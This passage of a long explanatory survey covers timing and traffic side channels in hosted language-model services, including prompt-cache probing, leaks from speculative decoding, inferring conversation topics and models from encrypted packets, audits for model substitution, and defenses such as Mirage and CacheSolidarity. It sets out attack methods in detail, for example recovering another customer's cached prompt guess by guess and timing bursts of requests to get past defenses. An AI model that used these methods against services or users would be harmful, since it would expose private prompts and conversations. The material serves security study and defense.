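The opposite failure, which is easier to overlook, occurs when the service has already cached the text in the "miss" group. Both groups are then fast, and the test shows no difference. Addagada guarded against this by starting every prompt in that group with unique text and checking that the server's own cache hit rate stayed below 5%. It was 0.7%. He also rejected any miss time too short for the chip to achieve at its maximum speed. An outsider can't read the server's counter but can use unique text and look for miss times that seem too short.

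A positive control makes a null result more convincing. The tester can use the same setup to look for a difference that must exist, such as the extra time a much longer prompt takes. If the test misses that difference too, its failure to find a cache means very little. If the test detects the difference, the tester can reasonably say that any time saved by caching was less than a stated amount, on that route and at that time. The DeepSeek result shows why the tester should not conclude that the service has no cache.

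### What one measurement can show

Sun and Xiao measured how much a single response time reveals on current services. They sent either a 64-token prompt or a much longer one, chosen at random, and calculated how often someone could tell which it was from the time to first token alone. Guessing would be right half the time. All the text was new, so caching did not affect the results. The extra wait for the longer prompt was the time the service took to process the additional tokens, which is roughly the time a cache hit on those tokens would save.

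| Service | Extra wait for about 98,000 tokens | Correct guesses | Extra wait for about 16,000 tokens | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Haiku 5.5) | 1,441 ms | 99% | 338 ms | 74% |
| Gemini (3.5 Flash-Lite) | 759 ms | Over 99% | 95 ms | 71% |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 381 ms | 90% | 40 ms | 56% |

One measurement was thus nearly conclusive on two of the services when the prompt was as long as a novel. For a prompt of 16,000 tokens, or about 12,000 English words, it was only moderately informative on Anthropic and Gemini and barely better than chance on OpenAI. A cache hit on a typical page of text would be much harder to recognize.

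An instant rejection is easier to recognize from one reply, because a large model usually takes much longer to answer. But if response times have a spread of 300 milliseconds, detecting the delay that a 25-millisecond guardrail adds to accepted replies would take about 2,260 requests per group.

Repeated measurements help when the tester can create new examples. Sun and Xiao looked for cache hits on openings of 7,168 tokens in their own test cluster. They could tell a hit from a miss 70% to 75% of the time using one response time, and at least 95% of the time using 32. The 32 responses were either all hits or all misses, and each had a different opening.

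But someone checking whether a particular prompt is in the cache can't collect 32 such measurements. The first attempt caches the prompt, so later attempts are hits whether or not anyone else had sent it. Sending the attempts together hardly helps. When Sun and Xiao sent eight at almost the same moment, usually within 14 milliseconds, only the first to reach each server was a fair test. On clusters of two and four servers, an average of 1.6 to 3.1 of the eight measurements were useful.

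## What timing has revealed about the models and machinery behind services

A tester who wants to learn how a service works, rather than whether a particular prompt is cached, can keep sending new prompts until the noise averages out. Interpreting the results is harder, because response times can show that a service treats two groups of requests differently, but to draw conclusions about the model or the servers, the tester also has to make assumptions about how such systems work and rule out other causes.

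### The design of an OpenAI embedding model

The best-supported claim of this kind is that text-embedding-3-small, the OpenAI embedding model from the Stanford audit, is a decoder-only Transformer. The model produces embeddings, lists of numbers that software uses to compare texts by meaning. OpenAI had published nothing about its design. Gu and colleagues inferred it after finding that the model responded faster to a text whose opening it had recently processed, even if the ending was new.

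The Transformer is the standard design for language models. A decoder-only Transformer processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, while an encoder also uses the tokens after it. Virtually all chat models are decoder-only, but embedding models can be either, so the finding was new information.

Suppose a service processes "The bank raised its interest rates" and then "The bank raised its flood defenses". In a decoder-only model, the keys and values for the first four words don't depend on what follows, so the service can reuse them. In an encoder, the last two words affect how the model represents "bank", so the keys and values for "bank" would be different from the second layer on, and the service would have to compute them again.

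The service could also have saved time by storing embeddings and reusing one whenever a new text was similar enough, as a semantic cache does with replies. Gu and colleagues checked this by changing the ending of the text, and the embedding changed too. A stored embedding would have stayed the same, so the model must have processed the new ending.

The conclusion still depends on the model being a Transformer. A recurrent network, an older design, reads from left to right and keeps a running summary of the text. A service could store the summary at the end of a shared opening and continue from there, which would produce the same time saving and the same change in the embedding. An OpenAI model of this period is much more likely to be a Transformer, but that judgment comes from general knowledge of the field, not from the measurements.

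Another, less obvious gap is that OpenAI could have used an inexact form of caching on an encoder. Gu and colleagues mention methods that reuse keys and values without preserving the model's exact behavior. With such a method, the embedding would still have changed with the text's ending, but it would have been slightly wrong. A tester could check by requesting the embedding of one text twice, once after caching only its opening and once from scratch. A decoder-only model should return almost the same numbers both times.

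A model can be decoder-only even if timing tests detect no caching. Gu and colleagues detected none in embedding models from Google, Cohere and Mistral. Those models could be encoders, decoder-only models without a cache, or decoder-only models with a cache that the tests missed, as happened with DeepSeek.

### Clues about servers and stored numbers

The audit's evidence that this model ran on several servers with separate caches is weaker. The model needed many priming requests, but the service might have cached a text only after receiving it several times. The series of 25 identical requests is better evidence, because ten of the fifteen responses after the first fast one were slow again. With a single cache, responses should have stayed fast once the text was cached, unless the cache discarded its contents almost immediately. Separate servers are therefore likely but not certain.

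Gu and colleagues also found that when they sent the same text repeatedly, each number in the embedding differed by about 0.00001 to 0.0001 between the fast responses and most of the slow ones. They suggest that the cache stores keys and values with fewer digits of precision than a fresh calculation uses. Some slow responses contained a third version of the embedding, perhaps because a different type of chip produced it.

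Lower precision is only one possible cause. Chips round intermediate results, so the same sum can come out slightly different when the chip groups its terms differently. A cache hit changes the grouping because the chip has fewer tokens to process at once. The numbers are good evidence that the fast responses came from a different calculation, which supports treating them as cache hits, but they are much weaker evidence about how the cache stores its contents.

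### Why decoding speed can depend on the text

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them together in one run. This saves time because checking several tokens takes the large model about as long as producing one. The service keeps the drafted tokens before the first one the large model rejects, replaces that one with the large model's choice, and starts a new draft from there.

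Suppose the small model drafts $k$ tokens at a time and the large model accepts each with probability $a$, independently of the others. On average, one run of the large model then yields

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k = \frac{1 - a^{k+1}}{1 - a}$$

tokens. With drafts of four tokens, this is about 4.1 if the large model accepts 90% of them and 1.9 if it accepts half. Ignoring the time spent on drafting, the text would arrive more than twice as fast in the first case.

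*Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) explains that the acceptance rate depends on how predictable the text is. A small model can easily guess what follows "17, 18, 19" but not the next entry in a list of random numbers. Ordinary decoding takes about the same time for both. So if a model writes predictable text faster, the service probably uses speculative decoding or another method that does less work on easy tokens.

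### The experiments of 2024

Carlini and Nasr first tested this on their own server, where they ran open models with five such methods, encrypted the connection and recorded only when packets arrived. After fitting a statistical model to 100 earlier queries, they could tell almost every time whether a user had asked for the first 50 numbers in order or for 50 random numbers. They could also tell simulated conversations about medical symptoms from conversations about programming, with success rates of 89.5% to 99.8% after several exchanges.

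On commercial services, researchers have to infer the method from the timing. Carlini and Nasr sent GPT-4 easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and hard ones, such as writing a program to check whether a number is prime. They timed the first 100 tokens of each reply. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 took equally long for both. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo, from around the turn of the year, was 10% faster on the easy requests, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on the easy ones.

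The researchers concluded that OpenAI had begun to use decoding methods whose speed depends on the text. The June 2023 release works as a control, because if the easy requests were faster for an ordinary reason, such as a shorter prompt, they should have been faster there too. Counting only the first 100 tokens also rules out reply length as the cause.

The gaps between tokens make it less likely that OpenAI was instead sending easy requests to a smaller model. When an OpenAI model wrote numbers in order, its pace changed at about the fiftieth token, from steady output to a delayed token followed by two very fast ones. When it wrote random numbers, the pace stayed the same throughout. A router that chooses a model before the reply begins would not cause a change partway through, whereas accepted drafts would produce tokens in quick groups. Carlini and Nasr did not identify the method, and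 several could explain the timings.

Carlini and Nasr's attack on GPT-3.5 distinguished the two requests for numbers 94.7% of the time. On Claude 3 Opus, it at first succeeded only 60% of the time, not far above guessing, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, so the gaps between packets didn't match the gaps between tokens. Each token traveled in a record of about 150 bytes, so the size of a packet showed how many it contained. After they corrected for this, the attack succeeded every time. Someone who looked only at arrival times might have concluded that Claude's decoding speed hardly depended on the text.

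Over a month of tests, the timing attack kept working on Claude models. On GPT-3.5, its accuracy suddenly dropped to the level of guessing, which suggests that OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. On GPT-4, its accuracy declined gradually, which repeated server changes or a shift in customer traffic could explain.

These results describe services of 2023 and 2024, whose models are all now old, but researchers still study the underlying effect. *Speedbumps* (2026) looks for inputs that make speculative decoding less efficient. An attacker could use such inputs to slow a service down.

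### Packet sizes and topics

Speculative decoding affects the size of packets as well as their timing, because a successful draft can put several tokens into one packet. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) compared the two signals on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the client. The server ran Llama 3 8B with speculative decoding, and the user asked one of 50 medical questions. An eavesdropper could identify the question 77.6% of the time from packet sizes and 14.4% of the time from arrival times, compared with 2% by guessing.

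In a simulation of heavy server traffic, accuracy using arrival times fell to 6.4%, while accuracy using packet sizes did not change, because traffic delays packets without making them larger. Arrival times contain information about speculative decoding, but on a remote server, variable delays can obscure much of it.

Response time would still reveal information if speculative decoding were turned off. *Time Will Tell* (2024) uses the total response time to estimate how many tokens a reply contains, which can reveal, for instance, the language of a translation. The method works with any model that generates one token at a time.

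Eavesdroppers can use the timing and size of encrypted packets to identify a conversation's topic without knowing which decoding method a service uses. For *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recorded encrypted replies from 28 commercial models to questions about whether money laundering is legal and to thousands of unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations. On a scale where a perfect classifier scores 100% and guessing scores about 50%, the best classifier scored above 98% for 17 of the models.

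Most of that accuracy came from packet sizes. For Mistral Large, one type of classifier scored 100% with sizes alone and 64.3% with times alone. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, another type scored higher with times (83.4%) than with sizes (78.5%). Google sent about 18 tokens at once, which hides the length of individual tokens. OpenAI and Microsoft later added random padding to their streamed replies. The experiment shows that encrypted traffic can expose a conversation's topic, but not which part of the service causes the pattern.

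### Identifying a model from its traffic

Traffic patterns may differ between models as well as between topics. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) had six small models repeat the same text on the same chip, and the patterns of gaps between tokens differed visibly between models. Alhazbi and colleagues then identified models, including 10 proprietary ones, from the timing and size of packets, and reported high accuracy over several kinds of network.

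They attribute the rhythm to the combination of the model's architecture, size and hardware. Moving a model to a different chip could therefore change its rhythm, which makes it harder to recognize on an unfamiliar server. Pauses and bursts in network traffic also alter the observed timing.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues ran a much larger test for *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026). They sent 60 prompts to each of 10 models, 100 times each, and recorded the encrypted traffic. Their classifier identified the right model 97.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a separate test with 20 models, it was right 92.2% of the time.

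To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers retrained it on each type of information alone, and then on everything except that type. They used one reply per prompt from each model, which lowered overall accuracy slightly.

| Information | Accuracy when used alone | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 95.7% | – |
| Bursts | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% | 95.8% |
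| Timing | 66.5% | 95.7% |

Timing alone identified the model far more often than guessing, but removing the separate timing measurements made no difference to accuracy. A classifier can therefore identify models very accurately without a detailed record of delays. Timing may still have helped, because the burst measurements combine how much data each burst (an unbroken run of packets in one direction) contains with how long it lasts and how far apart bursts are.

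The 97.7% figure also doesn't measure how often an eavesdropper could identify a commercial model. Pouryousef and colleagues ran open models with roughly 3 to 15 billion weights on their own server. The classifier could choose only from models it had been trained to recognize, so it would mislabel any other model as one of them. In one test, adding instructions before and after the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

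The classifier may have recognized a detail of the server's formatting rather than the model itself. For each model, the smallest burst in a reply was almost the same size every time, and the ten models had eight different sizes among them. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that this could come from how the server starts, ends or labels a stream. If each stream included the model's name, for example, a longer name would make a longer record, and a classifier could identify the model by the length of its name.

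Pouryousef and colleagues also found that when one model answered several kinds of prompt, the gaps between packets were longer for some kinds than for others. They warn that this comparison cannot separate the time the model spent generating tokens from the effects of the serving software and of dividing the text into packets.

For these reasons, they describe the pattern as a fingerprint of the deployed system, not of the model's architecture. The classifier easily distinguished two models built on the same 14-billion-weight base, recognizing one 100% of the time and the other 96.7%. Further training had probably changed how one of them wrote. Most of the classifier's errors came from confusing two models with different architectures. A matching traffic pattern is therefore evidence that somebody is running the same system as before, but much weaker evidence of what kind of model it contains.

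### Can timing show which model a router chose?

A tester may not be able to tell from speed alone which model wrote a reply, because a single model can write at different speeds. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo wrote easy text twice as fast as hard text. Suppose a router sends each request either to a small model that takes 10 milliseconds per token or to a large one that takes 20. The reply speeds would form two clusters, but a single model with speculative decoding could produce the same clusters. It would also be fast on the same requests, because routers tend to send easy requests to smaller models.

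Having the service write the same text every time, as Alhazbi and colleagues did, may also keep the choice of model constant, because a router chooses a model according to the content of the request. A better test would keep the output fixed and change the request around it, perhaps by putting a difficult question in the prompt but asking the model to ignore it and copy a given paragraph. If the speed changed, routing would be more likely, although the server load could also have changed.

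Customers of routing products can often look up which model handled their request. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms and found that five routing products (OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock's prompt routing and Not Diamond) return or record the chosen model in a named field. Anyone with access to that field doesn't need to infer the model from response times.

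Chen ran 1.7 million real chat requests through routers, including RouteLLM, an open-source router that picks either a strong or a weak model. At one setting, RouteLLM sent requests involving harassment or self-harm to the strong model 19 percentage points less often than comparable requests of the same length. So if traffic exposed the router's choice, an eavesdropper who can't see the field would get a hint about the topic. Chen notes that this may be possible but did not measure it.

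### Can timing show that a provider swapped models?

A named field is useful only if the operator fills it in honestly, and some resellers have a financial reason not to. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of the endpoints failed a model identity check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

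Speed can contradict a seller's claim. Erdil estimates that GPT-4 could write at most 56 tokens per second on H100 chips. If a service claimed to run it on that hardware and wrote 300 tokens per second, even speculative decoding would be unlikely to explain the difference. But the seller could say that it used newer chips, and an outsider usually couldn't check.

A provider that swaps models on only some requests is also hard to detect. Suppose the substitute finishes a reply one second sooner on average, and response times have a spread of one second. If the provider swaps every request, the sample-size formula gives about 16 requests per group. If it swaps 30% of them, the average difference falls to 0.3 seconds and the tester needs about 174 per group. At 5%, the tester needs about 6,280. However many requests the tester sends, they can establish only that the speed differs, which could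 be because the provider uses different hardware.

### Auditing the text instead

Zhang, Zhang and Qin designed an audit called IRIS that examines the text a service returns instead of its response time. The auditor requests random numbers or short random strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way. One might choose 7 too often, for example, and another might avoid repeating a digit. These biases come from the model's probabilities, so network delays don't affect them.

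The auditor first collects answers from a trusted source of the advertised model and from a library of possible substitutes, and trains a classifier on 179 features of the text. The classifier gives each answer from the suspect service a score:

$$s(y) = -\log P(\text{trusted model} \mid y)$$

where $y$ is the answer. An answer that is unusual for the trusted model gets a high score. If the average over many answers is above a threshold set in advance, the audit reports a substitution. A small trial run also determines how many requests the auditor needs, before the auditor sends any to the suspect service.

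IRIS identified the right model among 17 on OpenRouter 68% of the time from a single answer and 98% of the time from 32 answers. The same model answered every request within a test, so each answer added evidence about that model.

If a provider swaps models on only some requests, the average may hide it. IRIS therefore counts the individual answers that score above a cutoff. Let $f$ be the share of the suspect's answers above it, $\alpha$ the share expected from the trusted model and $q$ the share expected from the substitute. The estimated fraction of requests that went to the substitute is

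$$\hat{\epsilon} = \frac{f - \alpha}{q - \alpha}$$

Suppose 2% of the trusted model's answers and 80% of the substitute's are above the cutoff. If 25.4% of the suspect's answers are above it, the estimate is (0.254 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 30%.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues mixed real answers from pairs of OpenRouter models, as if a provider had sent 30% of requests to a substitute model. With 80 answers, IRIS detected the mixture 85% of the time on average and raised a false alarm in 1.7% of honest cases. Its estimate of the substituted fraction was typically within 0.04 of the true value when the substitute was in the library. The 85% average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs that were too hard to tell apart, often because the models were closely related, such as two members of the GPT-4 family.

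A less strict version of the test needed about 8 requests to detect a 40% swap, 16 for 20%, 32 for 10% and 64 for 5%. Halving the swapped fraction doubled the number of requests, whereas it would quadruple the number in a comparison of average response times. In a text audit, the number only doubles when some of the substitute's answers would be very rare from the trusted model. Closely related models produce few such answers, so the number quadruples in a text audit of them too.

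A failed IRIS audit shows that a service's answers differ from the reference, but it doesn't show that the provider substituted another model or meant to deceive anyone. When the researchers compared providers that all offered the same open model, the audit found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to real differences in how the providers ran the model, such as storing its weights at lower precision. The audit also needs a trusted reference, and Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that someone could train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

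Other text audits need even less output. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by the distribution of their one-word answers, in a study of 165 models on OpenRouter. With all 40 test questions, false alarms and misses each occurred 7.3% of the time at the threshold where the two rates were equal. With eight questions, or roughly a hundred requests, the rate was below 11%. That is accurate enough to select services for closer inspection, but a customer who accused a provider after one failed test would sometimes be wrong.

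Text audits can't replace timing for every purpose. An auditor who read only the text would have little chance of noticing standard speculative decoding, which doesn't change the probability of any reply, or a prompt cache, which changes the model's calculations by tiny rounding differences at most. But response times might not change if a provider replaced a model with another of the same size and design.

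The two kinds of audit are therefore most useful together. If a service becomes twice as fast but its random numbers still match the reference, the provider has probably changed its hardware or decoding method. A mismatch at the same speed probably means the provider has changed the model, its precision or its settings.

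## Can an operator hide the difference?

An operator decides when each reply leaves its servers, so it can deliberately change the timing evidence. It can remove the cause of a difference, for example by giving each customer a separate prompt cache. It can also hold fast replies until they take as long as slow ones, or add a random delay to every reply. Researchers have tested these defenses mainly on prompt caches, but much of the reasoning also applies to rejected inputs.

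### Separate caches

If customers don't share a cache, one customer's prompts can't speed up the replies to another's, so there is no difference to measure. Large providers already restrict sharing to a single account. The engine vLLM shares its cache by default, but according to Pennas and colleagues, its developers added an optional "salt" after a security flaw was disclosed. The salt is a value attached to each request, and a request can't match text cached under a different salt.

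The drawback of separate caches is that if 100 customers send the same long instructions, the service has to process them 100 times instead of once. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found that separate caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 2% to 9% on a model with 13 billion weights and by 8% to 39% on one with 70 billion. The slowdown depends on how much customers' prompts overlap. In the three collections of prompts they examined, the rate of reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63%.

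Separating caches also prevents sharing only between the groups the operator defines, which is why Fahey found cache sharing among people who used OpenRouter's default credentials.

### Why random delays average out

Suppose a cache hit saves 100 milliseconds, and the operator adds random delays that give response times a spread of 300 milliseconds. A single reply now reveals little, but the average of $n$ independent replies has a spread of only

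$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of one reply. For 100 replies, that is 30 milliseconds, much less than the saving. The random delays have nothing to do with the cache, so they largely cancel out and the 100-millisecond difference remains.

A tester would need about 141 requests per group to detect the saving, by the sample-size formula. The operator could raise that to about 14,100 by increasing the spread to 3 seconds, but every customer would notice. Even then, some replies would have hardly any added delay, so the tester could keep only the quickest ones, as Bortz and colleagues did.

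Someone who wants to know whether a particular prompt is in the cache can test it only once, because the first attempt spoils any repetition. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes a way to get many measurements from that one attempt, so random delays may be less useful here than they seem. A cache hit frees time on the chip, so the requests queued behind it all start earlier. On an otherwise idle server, a hit on 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner.

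An attacker can therefore send the prompt once, followed by a burst of their own one-token requests, and average the times of the burst. Sun and Xiao measured the attacker's advantage, which is how much more often the attacker answers "cached" when the text is in the cache than when it isn't. Perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0. To cut the advantage to 0.1, the average random delay had to be 9 to 16 times as long as the time shift, or between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply. With the noise Addagada had proposed, which has a spread of 20 milliseconds, the advantage was still about 0.99 for cache hits of 1,024 tokens or more.

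Random changes to network traffic have also had a limited effect on eavesdroppers. When McDonald and Bar Or injected fake packets at random intervals, their classifier's score fell only from 98.1% to 93.3%. Random padding, which disguises packet sizes, lowered the score on another service from 97.5% to 92.9%.

### Delaying replies to a common time

If hits and misses have exactly the same distribution of response times, an observer can't distinguish them by averaging many measurements. A thousand measurements of each would only give two more precise estimates of the same average.

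The whole distribution has to match, though. Suppose hits always take 150 milliseconds and misses take anywhere from 200 to 400, with an average of 300. Adding 150 milliseconds to every hit would make the averages equal, but any reply that took 250 or 350 milliseconds would have to be a miss.

One way to hide the gaps between tokens is to send messages on a fixed schedule, as Carlini and Nasr proposed in 2024. At each scheduled time, the server sends one token, or an empty message if no token is ready. With a message every 10 milliseconds, the text arrived with almost no extra delay, but the empty messages increased traffic by 50% to 300%. With a message every 80 milliseconds, traffic increased by less than 10% and each token arrived 4 to 13 milliseconds late.

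A steady pace still reveals how long the reply is, and the length can be sensitive. *Time Will Tell*, also from 2024, describes an attack that used the length of a model's explanation to infer how the model had classified a text, for example as positive or negative. As a defense, the researchers changed the instruction "Provide an explanation" to "Provide a 60-word explanation". On three tasks where the attack had worked well, its success rate fell from 88.2% to 61.9% against GPT-4o but barely changed against Gemma2-9B, a smaller open model, going from 79.3% to 80.3%.

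Instructing the model to write replies of uniform length doesn't guarantee that it will, but an operator can enforce a uniform response time by delaying shorter replies. The same researchers estimated how much this would slow translation if every language had to take as long as the slowest. Response times would increase by an average of about 13% for two models and 93% for a third, which needed roughly twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages.

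Fixed delays have a similar problem with caching, because a cache hit that takes as long as a miss saves the customer no time. Chu and colleagues reject padding and random delays partly for this reason.

### How Mirage works

Mirage, which Yan and Zhang published in November 2026, delays replies only when someone seems to be probing the cache. It is designed to stop attackers from reconstructing a secret prompt piece by piece. An attacker who knows that a prompt contains "The patient's name is" can send that opening, or prefix, with one name after another and look for a fast reply. An ordinary user rarely tries many continuations of the same prefix in quick succession.

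Mirage therefore counts them. For each prefix that the operator treats as sensitive, it keeps a risk score, which fades by 0.5% per second. Each new continuation adds 1, so the score becomes

$$S_{\text{new}} = 0.995^{\,t} \, S_{\text{old}} + 1$$

where $t$ is the number of seconds since the last update. Repeating an earlier continuation adds nothing. With the default threshold of 1, the first new continuation passes without delay. A second one soon afterwards raises the score to nearly 2, and Mirage begins to delay replies under that prefix. If no new continuation arrives, the score takes about 138 seconds to fall from 2 back to 1.

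To choose the delay, Mirage estimates how long a cache miss would take. It fits a straight line to recent requests that found nothing in the cache, and sets a target for the first token:

$$\tau = 1.2\,(a + bL + q) + \epsilon$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, $a$ the fixed overhead and $b$ the time per token. The term $q$ is an allowance for slow misses, large enough to cover 97% of recent ones. The factor of 1.2 is a safety margin, and $\epsilon$ is a random extra of up to 10 milliseconds. The estimate rises when the server is busy because recent misses take longer.

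Mirage then delays every token of the reply by the same amount. If a hit has its first token ready after 150 milliseconds and the target is 418, Mirage sends each token 268 milliseconds late. If it delayed only the first token and the model took 20 milliseconds per token, another 13 tokens would pile up and arrive in a burst, which would reveal that the reply had been ready earlier.

The same target applies to misses, so hits and most misses appear to take the same time. Replies wait at the gateway, so the chips are free to work on other requests. If several guesses under one prefix arrive together, Mirage also releases the replies in random order, because some engines process the prompt with the longest cached opening first.

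### How well it hides cache hits

Yan and Zhang trained classifiers to distinguish hits from misses and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

| Evidence and model | Without Mirage | With Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival times of 16 tokens, Llama 3 8B | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Arrival times of 16 tokens, DeepSeek 14B | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| First-token times from 20 repeats, Qwen 1.8B | 0.962 | 0.53 |

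They also ran three published attacks. On the 14-billion-weight model, one attack recovered the first hidden token 92.4% of the time without a defense and 0.2% of the time with Mirage. Separate caches worked about as well, keeping the rate at 0.5% or less.

The remaining difference is small but not zero, and a small mismatch can also build up over repeated measurements. If $g$ is the largest advantage that one reply can give an attacker, the advantage from $R$ independent replies is at most

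$$1 - (1 - g)^R$$

If the match is perfect, $g$ is zero and repeats don't help. Yan and Zhang estimate a gap of about 0.06 from the score of 0.53. If every reply had a gap that large, the bound would reach 0.71 after 20 repeats. But the classifier had already used 20 repeats to score 0.53, so the gap for one reply is probably much smaller, though a better classifier might find a larger gap.

The margin above a typical miss mattered. Yan and Zhang also tried giving each hit a delay drawn from the distribution of recent misses. This added only 10 milliseconds on average, compared with 35 for the standard version, but the classifier scored 0.67. The misses in the attacker's test were slower than typical recent misses, so some of the delayed hits were still too fast.

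### What Mirage costs

When nobody is probing, Mirage adds little delay. On public prompts, the median time to first token stayed within 1.5% of the time without a defense, while separate caches added 44% to 46% on the 14-billion-weight model.

In a harder test, 64 customers shared one sensitive prefix and one risk score on Llama 3 8B. Their ordinary requests looked like an attack, so Mirage delayed many of them. The table gives the time to first token in milliseconds.

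| Defense | 8 requests per second | 16 requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 542 |
| Mirage | 91 | 611 |
| Separate caches | 88 | 1,858 |

At the lower rate, Mirage was no faster than separate caches, since it made customers wait about as long as a miss would take. It was faster when the server was close to full capacity. With separate caches, the chips had to process the shared text again for each customer, which created a long queue.

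In another test with a single score, Mirage delayed 93% of legitimate requests, which took 87 milliseconds instead of 25. Giving each logged-in user a separate score reduced that share to zero, but only in a simulation. All the experiments used models with at most 14 billion weights, each on a single chip, so the results could differ for a large commercial model.

### What Mirage leaves exposed

Mirage doesn't delay the reply to the first guess. An attacker rebuilding a long secret needs many guesses, so one undelayed reply helps little. But someone who already has a complete document and wants to know whether another customer has sent it may need only one guess. An operator can prevent this by delaying every request under a sensitive prefix. In a test of that setting, an honest user's first request took 417 milliseconds instead of 150.

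A patient attacker could also wait for the score to fade between guesses. Yan and Zhang tested this under conditions that favored the attacker: the victim's text never left the cache, and the attacker's own guesses didn't disturb it. The attack succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for random guessing. On a busy service, new text would often push the victim's text out of the cache before the attacker finished, though some providers keep cached text for as long as 24 hours. Mirage pools anonymous visitors under one score but scores logged-in accounts separately, so an attacker with several accounts would presumably get an undelayed guess on each.

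Mirage also depends on the operator to identify sensitive prefixes, because it ignores any that the operator treats as public. It doesn't hide packet sizes or the number of tokens in a reply.

The burst attack described by Sun and Xiao is a more basic problem because it worked even against an idealized defense that made the reply to a cache hit look exactly like the reply to a miss. The requests queued behind the hit still finished early, and the attacker's advantage was 0.96 to 0.99. Sun and Xiao didn't test Mirage, but it should have the same weakness because it leaves the engine's schedule unchanged and delays only replies under a suspicious prefix. However, the attack needs a short period in which few other requests arrive, and they tried it only on their own servers.

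They also prove that any speedup a customer gets because other people sent the same text is evidence that those people sent it. An operator that wants to leak nothing must therefore keep all the saved computing time for itself instead of speeding up replies. Sun and Xiao recommend separate caches for groups that don't trust one another.

### CacheSolidarity's selective isolation

CacheSolidarity, a defense that Pennas and colleagues built, limits how much cached text customers can reuse rather than delaying replies. It records which customer created each cached block. When a different customer first reuses a block, CacheSolidarity allows it but flags the last block that the two prompts have in common. After that, other customers can reuse text up to the flag, but beyond it they can reuse only blocks they created themselves.

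Suppose one customer's prompt contains a company's standard instructions followed by the name John Doe. An attacker sends the same instructions with a different name, and CacheSolidarity flags the end of the instructions. If the attacker then tries "John Doe", the service reuses the instructions but computes the name from scratch, so the correct guess is no faster than a wrong one.

CacheSolidarity allowed up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency than separate caches. Its average performance across the test workloads was within 5% to 10% of ordinary shared caching, and its checks took 0.007 milliseconds per request. An operator can set it to switch off automatically when conditions such as heavy traffic make cache hits and misses hard to distinguish.

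In tests, CacheSolidarity left about 4% of real prompts unprotected. In some of these, the secret was in the first block, so there was no earlier block to flag. In others, the attacker guessed correctly on the first try. Pennas and colleagues acknowledge that closing either gap would mean returning to separate caches. SafeKV, a rival system by Chu and colleagues, shares only text that a detector judges harmless. It left about 3% of prompts unprotected in the same tests because the detector missed indirect clues, such as "I work in the only bakery in the city".

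Sun and Xiao attacked CacheSolidarity with its protection always on and detected the first reuse of another customer's text with an advantage of 0.98. CacheSolidarity's flags also leaked information, because a flag left by one customer's request changes how much of a later prompt the service can reuse. An attacker could measure that change and infer the earlier request with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

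### Holding back rejections

A service can't remove the cause of a fast rejection as cleanly as it can separate caches. It would have to run the main model on every input it intended to reject, which wastes computing time and defeats part of the purpose of checking first. Holding the error until a normal first token would be due takes much less computation, because the gateway only has to run a timer and keep the connection open.

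Delaying errors mainly inconveniences honest users. If a format error takes 5 milliseconds, a developer can test 200 deliberately malformed requests, one after another, in one second. If the service holds each error for 1.3 seconds, the same test takes more than four minutes. Programs that wait for an error before correcting a request or trying another provider would slow down too.

Holding back only some rejections has an uneven effect on what a tester can infer. In the earlier invented example, the service rejected half of all requests, and 95% of rejections but only 1% of answers arrived within 150 milliseconds. Now suppose the service holds back half of its rejections. Out of 2,000 requests, 1,000 are rejections. The service delays 500 of these, and 475 of the other 500 arrive fast. Of the 1,000 answers, 10 arrive fast. The chances become

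$$P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{fast}) = \frac{475}{475 + 10} \approx 0.98$$

$$P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{slow}) = \frac{525}{525 + 990} \approx 0.35$$

A fast reply is almost as informative as before, when the figure was 99%. But the chance that a slow reply is a rejection rises from about 5% to about 35%, so a tester can no longer be very confident that a slow reply is an answer. An operator might accept this result if it delayed only guardrail blocks and returned format errors immediately, because a fast reply would then reveal mostly the harmless rejections.

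If the service delayed every rejection, a slow reply would have about a 50% chance of being one, which is no better than the starting odds. But the 10 fast replies would all be answers, so response time would still reveal a little. To make the response times of rejections match those of answers, the service would have to send 1% of its rejections fast too.

A single fixed delay would also fail the prompt-length test, because every delayed error would take the same time. The operator would need a delay estimate that changes with prompt length and traffic, as in Mirage, and would have to send the error message at the pace of generated text. A rejected input would still take no time on the main model's chips, so requests queued behind it could finish earlier than if the model had processed it.

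None of this helps if a status code identifies the response as a rejection. Delaying rejections is useful mainly in a chat app that shows the same apology for guardrail blocks and model refusals.
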